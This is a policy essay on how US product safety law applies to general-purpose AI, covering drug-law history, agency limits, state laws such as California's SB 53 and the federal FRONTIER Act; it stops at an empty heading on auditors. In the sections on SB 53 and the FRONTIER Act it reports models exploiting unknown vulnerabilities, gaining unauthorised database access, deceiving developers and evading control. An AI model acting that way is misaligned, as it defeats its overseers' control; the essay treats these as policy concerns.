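# General-purpose AI and US product safety law: the regulatory gaps and the case for pre-market duties

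## How the United States regulates hazardous products

The United States has no single product safety law. Congress has written separate statutes for drugs, aircraft, pesticides, cars, toys and many other products, often after a run of deaths, and assigned them to agencies with different powers. Some statutes require manufacturers to convince the government that a product is safe before selling it, while others let manufacturers certify their own products and have agencies intervene when something goes wrong. General-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, came onto the market without a statute of their own, and no federal law requires their developers to pass a safety check before release.

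### What a general-purpose model is

An AI model is a program that gets its behaviour from training on data, whereas ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, applies the term "general-purpose" to models and systems "capable of performing a wide variety of tasks across different contexts". Firms other than the developer often adapt these models to a particular trade. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted by the European Commission, similarly defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", performs many distinct tasks competently and can be built into many other products. California's frontier AI statute of 2025, SB 53, defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output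 and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Under all of these definitions, the maker does not build or sell a general-purpose model for any single use.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators have mostly defined the category by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, and the European threshold for stricter duties is a tenth of that. The number is convenient because developers know it before the model exists, but it measures size, which is only a proxy for danger. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected in 2024 that the 10^26 threshold was just above the largest model then in use, so it covered no model in use, and that risk depends heavily on where people use a system. California's legislators partly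 conceded the point in their findings, which the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces in *California SB 53* (2025). They accepted that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risk too.

General-purpose AI is hard to regulate under product law because much of that law depends on intended use, the purpose for which a maker offers a product. A plant extract sold as a seasoning is a food, but the same extract sold as a cure for diabetes is a drug, with a different set of duties. A general-purpose model has no single intended use by which to classify it. The same model may tutor a child, draft a lease, explain a blood test and help somebody break into a server. If a company builds a diagnostic tool on the model and sells it to hospitals, the tool may well be a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate that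 company. But the developer of the underlying model has not offered it for any particular purpose. According to AI Now, existing agencies can study and regulate specific applications of AI within their own fields, but no agency is responsible for the technology those applications share.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, also examined whether drug-style regulation could apply to frontier AI, and they put the difficulty of defining the product first among the areas of poor fit. Drug regulation focuses on the molecule more than the firm, and the law helps define that unit through categories such as "Investigational New Drug". For an AI model, the possible units include the version first released, each later update, each variant that a customer has tuned on its own data, and the chatbot built on any of them. AI Now also asks which companies are in the AI market, since Walmart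 would count if developing a system for internal use were enough.

US law usually regulates products by their use, but Congress can write a more general law and has done so for industrial chemicals. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers these chemicals whatever people make from them, except those that other statutes already govern, such as drugs and pesticides. Since 2016, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had to judge a new chemical across its intended, known or "reasonably foreseen" uses. The uses of a language model are harder to foresee than those of a solvent.

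### Agencies have the powers Congress gives them

A federal agency has only the powers that a statute gives it, so it cannot start licensing a new product just because the product is worrying.

Recent Supreme Court decisions have tightened that limit. For forty years courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice, and judges now decide for themselves what the words mean. Two years earlier, *West Virginia v. EPA* held that an agency claiming power over a matter of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. Both rulings would make it harder for an agency to defend a sudden decision to read "device" or "consumer product" as covering a chatbot. In 2024 AI Now gave a smaller example, the FDA's attempt to treat tests that laboratories develop for their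 own use as medical devices. A federal court in Texas struck down that rule the following year.

The *Loper Bright* ruling still lets Congress expressly delegate authority to agencies, and AI Now advises anyone drafting an AI statute to do so. Congress can let an agency approve or reject products before sale, and also write binding technical rules, demand documents and testimony, study an industry without alleging wrongdoing, turn goods away at the border, or ban people who falsified records from the industry. AI Now nonetheless sees pre-market approval as the source of the FDA's power, because a company cannot sell a product that fails review. The closest equivalent in AI is FedRAMP, a certification that cloud services need before they can hold federal data, but it does not cover the industry as a whole.

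### The tools, from mildest to strictest

Most of American product law consists of seven tools in various combinations.

1. Liability. An injured person sues the maker, and a court decides whether the product was defective and what the maker owes. No agency need take part.
2. Recall. The maker must repair, replace or take back a product that people already own, either on its own finding or because an agency orders it.
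3. Incident reporting. The maker must tell an agency about injuries and malfunctions, so that the agency can spot a pattern that no single customer would see.
4. Self-certification. The maker declares that its product meets a published standard, and the regulator checks afterwards. In a tighter version, an accredited outside laboratory has to run the tests first.
5. Hazard plans with inspection. The maker works out what could go wrong in its process, sets controls and keeps records, and inspectors visit to see whether the plan is sound and the staff follow it. The food industry's version is HACCP, short for Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points.
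6. Pre-market notification. The maker sends the regulator a file and waits for a fixed period. If the regulator does not object, the maker may sell.
7. Pre-market approval. Nobody may sell the product until the regulator has reviewed the evidence and said yes.

The order is rough. For example, recalling two million cars hurts a company far more than submitting a file to a federal agency. Recalls and incident reporting are post-market duties because they arise after sale. A pre-market duty is anything the maker must do before selling, from filing a short notice to running ten years of clinical trials, so arguments for or against "pre-market regulation" of AI can refer to very different requirements.

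Notification and approval look similar on paper, but if the regulator does nothing, a product can go on sale under notification and not under approval. An understaffed agency therefore holds up products under an approval system instead of letting them through.

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation more narrowly than most people who invoke the FDA. Under their definition, the regulator requires a firm to run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. The testing and the veto depend on each other. Many laws keep firms out of a market without requiring experiments, while others require tests but give the regulator no veto. For example, under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and his successor revoked, AI developers had to report certain test results but did not need permission to release their models. Because the regulator usually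 sets a higher bar than firms would set for themselves, approval regulation leads them to test more than they otherwise would. Drug companies also have reason to stay on good terms with reviewers because they expect to submit more drugs in the future. In Carpenter and Ezell's account, most of the cost of approval regulation comes from the experiments and comparatively little from the agency's decision.

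The two also point out that regulators almost never rely on approval alone. The FDA, for example, inspects factories, orders further trials after a drug goes on sale, collects reports of side effects and can pull the drug from the market. Patients can also still sue. An argument for liability is therefore not necessarily an argument against approval, or vice versa.

### How drug law moved up the scale

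Drugs were lightly regulated at first. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) recounts that under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, manufacturers submitted nothing to the government before selling a drug. The Act prohibited adulterated and misbranded products, but the government had to prove in court that a label was false before it could remove a drug. In 1910 officials seized a worthless product named Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer, and the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not cover false claims about whether a medicine worked. In 1912 Congress banned false therapeutic claims, but only where the seller intended to defraud. A former shirt salesman from Pittsburgh sold an extract of horsetail weed, under the name Banbar, as a treatment for diabetes. The government took him to court and produced the death certificates of diabetics who had used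 it, but the jury found in his favor.

A bill to replace the 1906 Act reached the Senate in 1933 and stalled. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee dissolved a new antibacterial drug in a chemical relative of antifreeze and sold the liquid, untested, as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed 107 people, many of them children. Analysts found that the contents matched what the company had declared. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, the company's only offence was using the word "elixir", which the rules reserved for medicines containing ethanol.

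Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1938. The Act required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before marketing it, which moved the burden of proof from the government to the company. The FDA describes this as pre-market approval in *Part II* of its history. Meadows explains more precisely that an application was approved automatically if the agency did not act on it within a set time. In practice, this was closer to requiring companies to notify the FDA and submit evidence of safety.

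Congress took the last step in October 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had kept the sleeping pill thalidomide off the American market while thousands of babies in Western Europe were born with malformations, and news of this revived a stalled debate about drug regulation. The amendments required firms to supply "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies that a drug worked for its intended use, and to get specific FDA approval before selling it. They also required companies to report adverse events.

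Two features of this history bear on any comparison with AI. First, existing bills advanced only after a disaster or a narrow escape from one. Second, the demand for proof developed alongside the means of supplying it, since controlled trials were still being developed in the years before 1962. Carpenter and Ezell likewise observe that the FDA's later standards advanced together with pharmacology and experimental design.

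### Where each product stands now

The table gives the main federal duties for nine kinds of product and for general-purpose AI, where state law also matters.

| Product | Who must show what to whom before sale or use | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | The maker shows the FDA, through controlled trials, that the drug is safe and works for its intended use. The FDA must approve. | Side-effect reports, factory inspections, further trials, new warnings, withdrawal |
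| Medical devices | For the riskiest class, the maker shows the FDA evidence of safety and effectiveness and needs approval. For most middle-risk devices, it notifies the FDA that the device is substantially equivalent to a lawful existing one and waits for clearance. Most low-risk devices need neither. | Injury and malfunction reports, inspections, recalls |
| Aircraft | The maker shows the Federal Aviation Administration, by analysis and by ground and flight tests, that the design meets airworthiness standards. The agency must certify it. | Defect reports, mandatory repairs, grounding |
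| Nuclear reactors | The applicant shows the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that site, design and operation meet safety rules. It needs the Commission's permission to build and to operate. | Inspectors stationed at the plant, event reports, shutdown orders |
| Pesticides | The maker gives the EPA test data showing no unreasonable adverse effects when people follow the label. The EPA must register the product. | Reports of harm, periodic re-review, cancellation |
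| New industrial chemicals | The maker notifies the EPA at least 90 days before manufacture and hands over the data it has. The EPA must reach a finding on risk. | Reports of substantial risk, limits on use, bans |
| Cars | The maker certifies to buyers that the car meets federal safety standards. No agency approves its safety. | Government spot tests, defect investigations, recalls |
| Children's products | An accredited laboratory tests the product against federal safety rules, and the maker or importer certifies it. No agency approves it. | Hazard reports, recalls |
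| Food | For most food, the maker shows nothing to anyone, though it generally needs a hazard plan. Meat and poultry need federal inspection, and some ingredients need FDA approval. | Inspections, reports of dangerous food, recalls |
| General-purpose AI | Federal law: nothing. In California, frontier developers publish a report at release, and the large ones also publish a safety framework. | In California, reports of critical safety incidents. Lawsuits anywhere. |

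Many hazardous products need no government safety approval before they are sold. Cars kill tens of thousands of people a year in the United States, and since the 1960s their makers have certified the safety of their own designs, including the brakes. A new model does need an EPA certificate for its emissions before it goes on sale. A new breakfast cereal can also reach the shops without any official having tested it.

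Who needs permission probably depends partly on how well regulators can check a product once it is in use, since danger alone plainly does not explain it. Crash standards specify the speed, the barrier and the dummy, so the government can buy a car from a dealer and repeat the test, and a recall can reach the rest of the fleet before most of the cars have failed. After a reactor accident, a recall would come too late to prevent most of the harm. But the pattern is loose, and much of it is due to history. Until 2016, a maker could go ahead with a new chemical if the EPA let the 90-day review period run out. Congress ended that default that year, much as it had for drugs in 1962.

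People who want approval for AI nearly always cite the FDA as a model, perhaps partly because it is well known. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for example, asked Congress for "an FDA-like regulatory regime". *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) searched across the federal agencies for useful models and scored each on measures such as how many restrictions it imposes, how often it fines large companies and how much its rules deal with uncertainty. The EPA scored highest by a wide margin, and the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the office that licenses rocket launches also ranked above the FDA. The scores are based partly on word counts in regulations, and the paper presents them only as a guide to what deserves study.

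The United States has few product safety rules for AI, though officials and companies have recently introduced voluntary measures. In June 2026 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up a voluntary arrangement for frontier models. Developers may give the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR; a draft in May had allowed 90. Some officials had talked of an "FDA for AI", but the final text rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Tech Policy Press's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have since promised the White House that they will hire outside safety auditors by 31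 December 2026. This commitment is also voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, found no date by which the auditors must finish.

California has gone furthest towards a binding duty. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency. The law has applied since January 2026 and mainly requires developers to publish information, without a waiting period or a regulator's approval. They must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the report must include the model's "intended uses", which are hard to define narrowly for a general-purpose model.

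Congress has not yet filled the gap. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious proposals in early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, but only the MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model.

The debate over what Congress should do now has three positions. The first is that existing agencies, consumer law and the courts already cover the important harms, and that Congress should regulate harmful uses rather than the models themselves. The second is that developers should disclose their safety practices and submit to outside audits, and that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model in an emergency. The third is that the most powerful models should not be released until a regulator has examined the evidence and approved them.

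## The case that existing law is enough

People who think existing law is enough argue that harm comes from particular uses of a model, that nearly every use already has a regulator who knows the field, and that those regulators can act without waiting for Congress. They add that rules on the models themselves would burden many harmless uses and soon go out of date.

### Why regulate uses and not models

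Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, compared AI to a hammer. If somebody hurts a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, and no legislature writes a special code for hammer factories. Perault, writing for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, saw the same pattern in the history of the internet. Congress put no duties on the protocols that carry web pages and email, and the people who built on them were responsible for what they did. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* applies this argument to fraud. It favors prosecuting fraudsters directly and calls it "a bank shot" to ask every toolmaker to assess whether a customer might commit fraud.

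The hammer is a convenient example, since cars and aircraft face federal design rules. Perault's position has support from the history of software but little from that of dangerous machinery, so the analogy depends on AI being more like software.

A better argument starts from how general the models are. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and two co-authors, 2025) compares older AI systems, which make one kind of prediction, with the generative models behind chatbots. A system that scores job applicants and one that scores tenants raise much the same concerns about discrimination and due process, so one set of rules can cover both. A generative model can also write children's stories, draft contracts and produce computer code, which raise concerns about unsuitable content, breaches of confidentiality and security holes. No single regulatory aim connects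 these concerns, so anyone writing one rule for all these uses has to rely on what the uses have in common, which is mostly technical, such as the model's size or the computation used to train it. The paper describes such rules as broad in scope but "shallow in substance".

They also expect these rules to become outdated. Developers keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of performance, so a computation threshold may miss a dangerous model next year while covering a large climate model that poses no threat. Companies can also design around a technical definition. When European law on genetically modified crops targeted those made with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, which may produce crops that are just as risky or riskier. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group that favours light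 regulation, uses the economists' term "targeting errors" for rules that prohibit beneficial uses and still miss actual harms.

The other complaint is cost. Perault argues that a large company can put dozens of lawyers on compliance and a startup cannot, so rules on development would entrench the biggest developers. This is a serious objection to a duty on every model, but a much weaker one to a bill that applies only above 10^26 operations, because few startups can afford a training run of that size. However, a high threshold is the sort of crude proxy that Wang and Barocas criticise, and lowering it to catch smaller dangerous models would expose startups to the compliance costs again.

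### Matching a use of AI to a statute

In *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues (2024) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) set out a method for checking, agency by agency, whether existing regulators can reach the uses of AI in their fields. The analyst picks a sector where companies are likely to adopt AI, narrows it to a subdomain and names particular uses. The analyst then finds the department with jurisdiction over the sector, the agency within it, the office that would handle each use and the statute that gives the office its authority. Comparing current rules with what the AI system would do shows where the gaps are. An official who already knows the agency can start with its offices and work back to the uses of AI they oversee.

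Corrigan and colleagues tried this on commercial aviation, which has long experience of automation. They looked at air traffic control and onboard aircraft systems, both of which fall under the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation. For onboard systems, the agency can use its powers to certify aircraft, license pilots and approve pilot training. Congress also made the FAA responsible for minimum safety standards for aircraft, engines, propellers and "appliances". In a shorter piece for the Council on Foreign Relations, the CSET researchers explained that this authority applies whether or not there is AI on the plane. The FAA runs air traffic control itself, and the law lets it develop, test and evaluate the systems needed for safe navigation. Corrigan and colleagues concluded that the FAA would need little or no new authority for either use of AI.

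The FAA was less well prepared in practice. Its procedures for approving software assume "repeatable and deterministic results", which are hard to get from a system that learned its behaviour from data, and they do not address the quality of that data. The agency did not appear to employ the experts it would need to revise these procedures. It had dealt with earlier shortages by delegating certification tasks to outside parties, and watchdog groups had warned for years that it supervised those parties poorly. There were also no common standards for testing AI systems. Corrigan and colleagues expected the lack of staff and agreed tests to hold back agencies across the government.

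Aviation is also about as favourable a sector as Corrigan and colleagues could have chosen, because the FAA can already veto new aircraft designs. Their study shows that an agency with approval power can extend it to AI inside the products it approves. An agency that can only sue after the event is in a weaker position. Corrigan and colleagues thought other regulators probably had the powers they needed, because many statutes apply to any technology, but they examined only aviation.

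They judged existing agencies the most effective route "at least in the near term", since a new AI agency would take years to fund and staff. They also thought it would be easier to teach industry experts about AI than to teach AI experts about every industry. But they accepted that certain chatbots "may not fall neatly under the jurisdiction of any particular agency", and left room for new powers over such general-purpose applications. That exception covers much of what the leading developers sell directly to the public.

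The argument from speed has also weakened since it was made in July 2024, because Congress could have used that time to build the slower alternative. It is also unclear whether existing agencies are quick. When President Trump told them in 2019 to review their powers over AI, the health department was one of the few that responded. By 2024, the FAA's joint work with NASA on certifying AI was going slowly.

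### Two camps with one slogan

In 2023 Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, declared that "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books" when she announced that agencies would enforce the law against AI companies. In March 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made almost the same remark, that there is "no AI exception to existing law", to explain why Congress had less need to write new laws.

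In 2024, *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* quoted Khan's remark and set out what enforcement might involve. Dobbs-Allsopp, Shaw and colleagues wrote it for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, and Governing for Impact, a regulatory policy group. They reviewed the powers of the White House, the Labor and Education Departments, and the housing and financial regulators, and made more than 80 recommendations.

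The plan was largely a stopgap. Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues called new legislation "vital" but did not expect Congress to pass any soon. They foresaw that the Supreme Court might end deference to agencies, as it did that year in *Loper Bright*, and acknowledged they had not analysed how each proposal would fare in court. The plan also needed a willing administration. They designed the recommendations to advance the principles of President Biden's AI order, which Trump later revoked.

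Cato and like-minded groups want few new rules. Commenting on a 300-page federal bill, the Cato Institute (2026) likened presuming to know where AI is heading in 2026 to presuming to know in 1996 where the internet was heading. It wants government to let entrepreneurs freely use a general-purpose technology and to respond narrowly to specific problems with specific applications. Americans for Prosperity's *Evaluating AI Policy Proposals* advises legislators to ask whether AI caused a problem or merely amplifies one that the law already governs. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a Harvard law journal article, offers "a defense of doing less". It argues that the common law, the general principles judges have built up case by case, can handle whatever technology comes next. ICLE's *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* describes most supposed AI harms as "new manifestations of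 familiar legal issues", for which victims can already sue developers under negligence and product liability law.

Even at Cato, some now see an opening for legislation. In November, Londono (2026) acknowledged in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the incoming Congress want heavy regulation. But because any bill would have to survive a presidential veto, Londono saw a chance for a light-touch law that "addresses core concerns".

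The two camps disagree most about agencies that leave their powers unused. Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues see this as a failure, while Cato thinks it may be the right result. The claim that existing law is enough can therefore imply a good deal of regulation or almost none.

### The White House position

The Trump administration's stated policy is close to Cato's. In December 2025 Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order aimed mainly at state law. It called for one "minimally burdensome" national standard instead of fifty state ones. Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to identify the most onerous of these laws and deny the states that have them some federal broadband money. He also told his advisers to draft a federal law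 that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI.

The law firm Lathrop GPM reads the order's underlying message as being that existing federal laws are sufficient, but the text does not quite support that reading. Trump asked for a new national standard and told the head of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. Such a disclosure standard would apply to models, not to their uses.

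In March 2026, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommended that Congress not "create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and instead rely on existing regulators with expertise in their fields and on industry-led standards. Kristian Stout of ICLE (2026) welcomed the framework's focus on harms "rather than speculative risks".

The administration kept to this position in public. In July the outgoing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan ruled out formal licensing (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026). In September Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is" (Gold, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, 2026). By October, however, Adam Conner, who co-wrote the Center for American Progress report, was describing a "de facto" licensing system for models (*The Many Open Questions About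 the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, 2026).

CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* points out that the March framework is not binding and does not make frontier risks a major focus. The framework asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies understand what frontier models can do and plan for the dangers. It would bar states from regulating AI development or penalising developers when others use their models unlawfully. CSET infers that the administration wants Congress to ban state regulation of development without regulating it federally.

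Parts of the framework are in tension with the idea that existing law is enough. The White House wants Congress to create a new product design duty, requiring AI services that minors are likely to use to include features that reduce the risk of self-harm and sexual exploitation. The framework's proposed ban on penalising developers for other people's unlawful conduct could also remove some of the lawsuits that ICLE relies on, if courts read "penalize" to include damages. States would keep their general laws on fraud and consumer protection, so it is hard to tell how many of those lawsuits would be barred.

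### Hazards without a regulated user

Existing law is enough only if the important hazards arise in uses that regulators already oversee. Many do. When a bank uses a model to refuse loans, its regulators can still ask how it made the decision. The argument is weaker when the user is not a supervised business, as when someone at home asks a chatbot about chest pain.

It is harder to argue that existing law is enough to deal with criminals. The law already prohibits what they do, and prosecution deters some of them. This partial deterrence may be tolerable for fraud, where the state can punish offenders and victims can sometimes recover their money, but it is poor protection against an attack that could kill thousands of people.

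Wang and Barocas criticize model rules but would accept them as a last resort. They would require that regulating by use be demonstrably impractical, that the harm be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and that the rule's benefits outweigh its costs. They see a case for such rules where the harm could be catastrophic, as with bioweapons or the loss of control over an advanced AI system, because acting after the harm occurs may be too late.

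Wang and Barocas's analysis of biological weapons also contains probably the best argument that defenders of existing law can make. An attacker has to get from an idea to a genome sequence, turn the sequence into a live organism, and then culture, test and spread it. Governments can intervene in the later steps by screening orders for biological material and licensing researchers who work with dangerous agents. If those controls hold, a model that explains the science removes only one of several barriers, and stricter laboratory rules might do more good than a law on models. But they warn that AI could also weaken the controls, because it might combine several stages into one, find a route to a weapon through unrestricted materials, or cut the time and cost that now deter people.

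The reply works less well for hazards that need no laboratory. A person can break into a computer network with little more than a computer, so a regulator has few physical steps to control. The government therefore depends heavily on better defences and on prosecution, and Trump told the Attorney General in June 2026 to make AI-enabled attacks a priority. If a developer loses control of a model during testing, the harm may occur before any customer has used the model.

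## The case for disclosure, audits and an emergency stop

When something goes wrong inside an AI company, its staff are the first to know, and no federal AI statute requires them to tell anyone. The middle position in the debate is a response to this lack of information. Its supporters think frontier models could cause a catastrophe, but they doubt that any regulator can yet define a safe model, which an agency would need to do before it could approve one. They would therefore start with disclosure, audits and an emergency stop, and leave stricter rules until legislators know more.

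*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the problem an "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, and those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Disclosure eases the dilemma because it produces evidence about the risks before anyone has to commit to a detailed rule. Drug law developed in much this way, with standards rising as the science advanced, but Congress acted only after disasters or near misses.

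### Regulating the company

A disclosure law has to define whom it covers. California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047 of 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a late amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. The governor vetoed the bill. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, criticised its model-based trigger and argued that a frontier AI law should cover large developers as organisations, whatever models they are training.

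Ball and Ramakrishnan didn't object to proxies in general, but they thought training computation was becoming a bad one. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The small model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though Ball and Ramakrishnan thought it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Models of this type also do better on many tasks when they have longer to think, which a count of training operations doesn't measure.

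The computation count is also hard to define. Developers train models partly on data generated by other models, and a statute would have to settle whether the computation behind that data counts. Training runs fail and restart from an earlier point. A future model might keep learning after release, so all its use could count as training. A developer might also use a regulated model to develop a more efficient design, then use that design to train a second model while staying under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought such questions had answers, but expected the answers to be complicated, to differ between states and to encourage gaming.

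Legislators could drop the proxy and cover any model with a dangerous property, such as a robust tendency to deceive people. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought it was too early for that. Researchers still disagreed about which properties were dangerous and how to measure them, and answering those questions would be much of the purpose of a frontier law.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested a trigger such as a company's total yearly spending on AI research or computing. They estimated that five to ten American firms were building frontier systems. The United States already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because financial products change too quickly for a rule on each one. A law aimed at the company can also cover risks that do not come from any single model, such as the theft of a secret training method or sabotage by an employee. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately left open how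 strict the duties should be, so a law requiring approval before release could use the same trigger.

Spending is a proxy too. A small company that cheaply copied a frontier model, or found a far more efficient way to train one, would escape the law. That weakness is tolerable if the law is mainly a way to learn about new risks, since those will probably appear first at the companies that spend most, but it is serious if the law is supposed to stop every dangerous release.

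### California and New York

California's second attempt, SB 53, combines the two triggers. It keeps SB 1047's computation threshold but places most duties on "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and responds to incidents. The legislature did not prescribe how strict the framework must be, but the developer is legally required to follow it. In its transparency report on each new model, the developer must also summarise its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks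 from models it is using internally.

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

Evidence on how well the law works is still thin. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary of incidents until 2027, and Ziosi and colleagues offer guidance on implementing the law more than they measure its effects. Ten months after the law took effect, they still considered some basic questions open, including which companies it should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. They wanted California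 to build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Some of the people involved now have a stake in the outcome, as one of the writers has since joined Anthropic and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has joined OpenAI.

The worry about incidents is well founded, because California's definition is narrow. The theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts without any injury, but only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that models have already exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. A developer could plausibly conclude that it did not have to report such an event if nobody was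 hurt. A law meant mainly to gather evidence should probably not leave that decision to the developer.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Like that law, it focuses on developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to publish a safety framework. But developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the act sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Ziosi and colleagues report that Illinois has adopted a similar approach.

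California does not require an independent audit, so its officials have to check developers' claims largely from documents the developers wrote. This makes verification under a "trust but verify" approach rather weak.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress took up audits in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Beyond frontier models, the draft covered workforce development, AI literacy and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

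Seven weeks later the two turned the frontier provisions into a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In a press release reproduced by Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", but said it still had flaws.

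The bill is about catastrophic risk, which it defines much as California does. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- it gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
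- it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The bill does not add together harms from separate incidents. If a chatbot encouraged a hundred people to hurt themselves on a hundred different occasions, the bill would not treat that as a catastrophe, even if the total exceeded 50. The bill also does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

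Developers fall into three tiers, and each tier adds to the duties of the one before it. The revenue and spending figures cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new or substantially modified model, at or before release. Incident reports within 72 hours. |
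| Large frontier developer | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A public safety framework, a yearly compliance audit, quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, and registration with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body, which reports at least every six months |

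The structure draws partly on the argument for regulating companies, although a developer's size matters only once it crosses the computation threshold. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that later modifications count towards that threshold as well as the original training run. This would cover some models that owe their abilities to heavy reinforcement learning, but it does not address computation at the time of use. The bill also authorises a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to raise the thresholds but not to lower them, so Congress would have to change the law if small models became dangerous. Because the upper tiers depend on both revenue and spending, a laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier.

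The definition of an incident is broader than California's. Developers must report any theft of a frontier model's weights and any loss of control, whether or not anybody gets hurt. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation, so a company that withheld a report for a year could owe $365 million.

### What the auditors would decide

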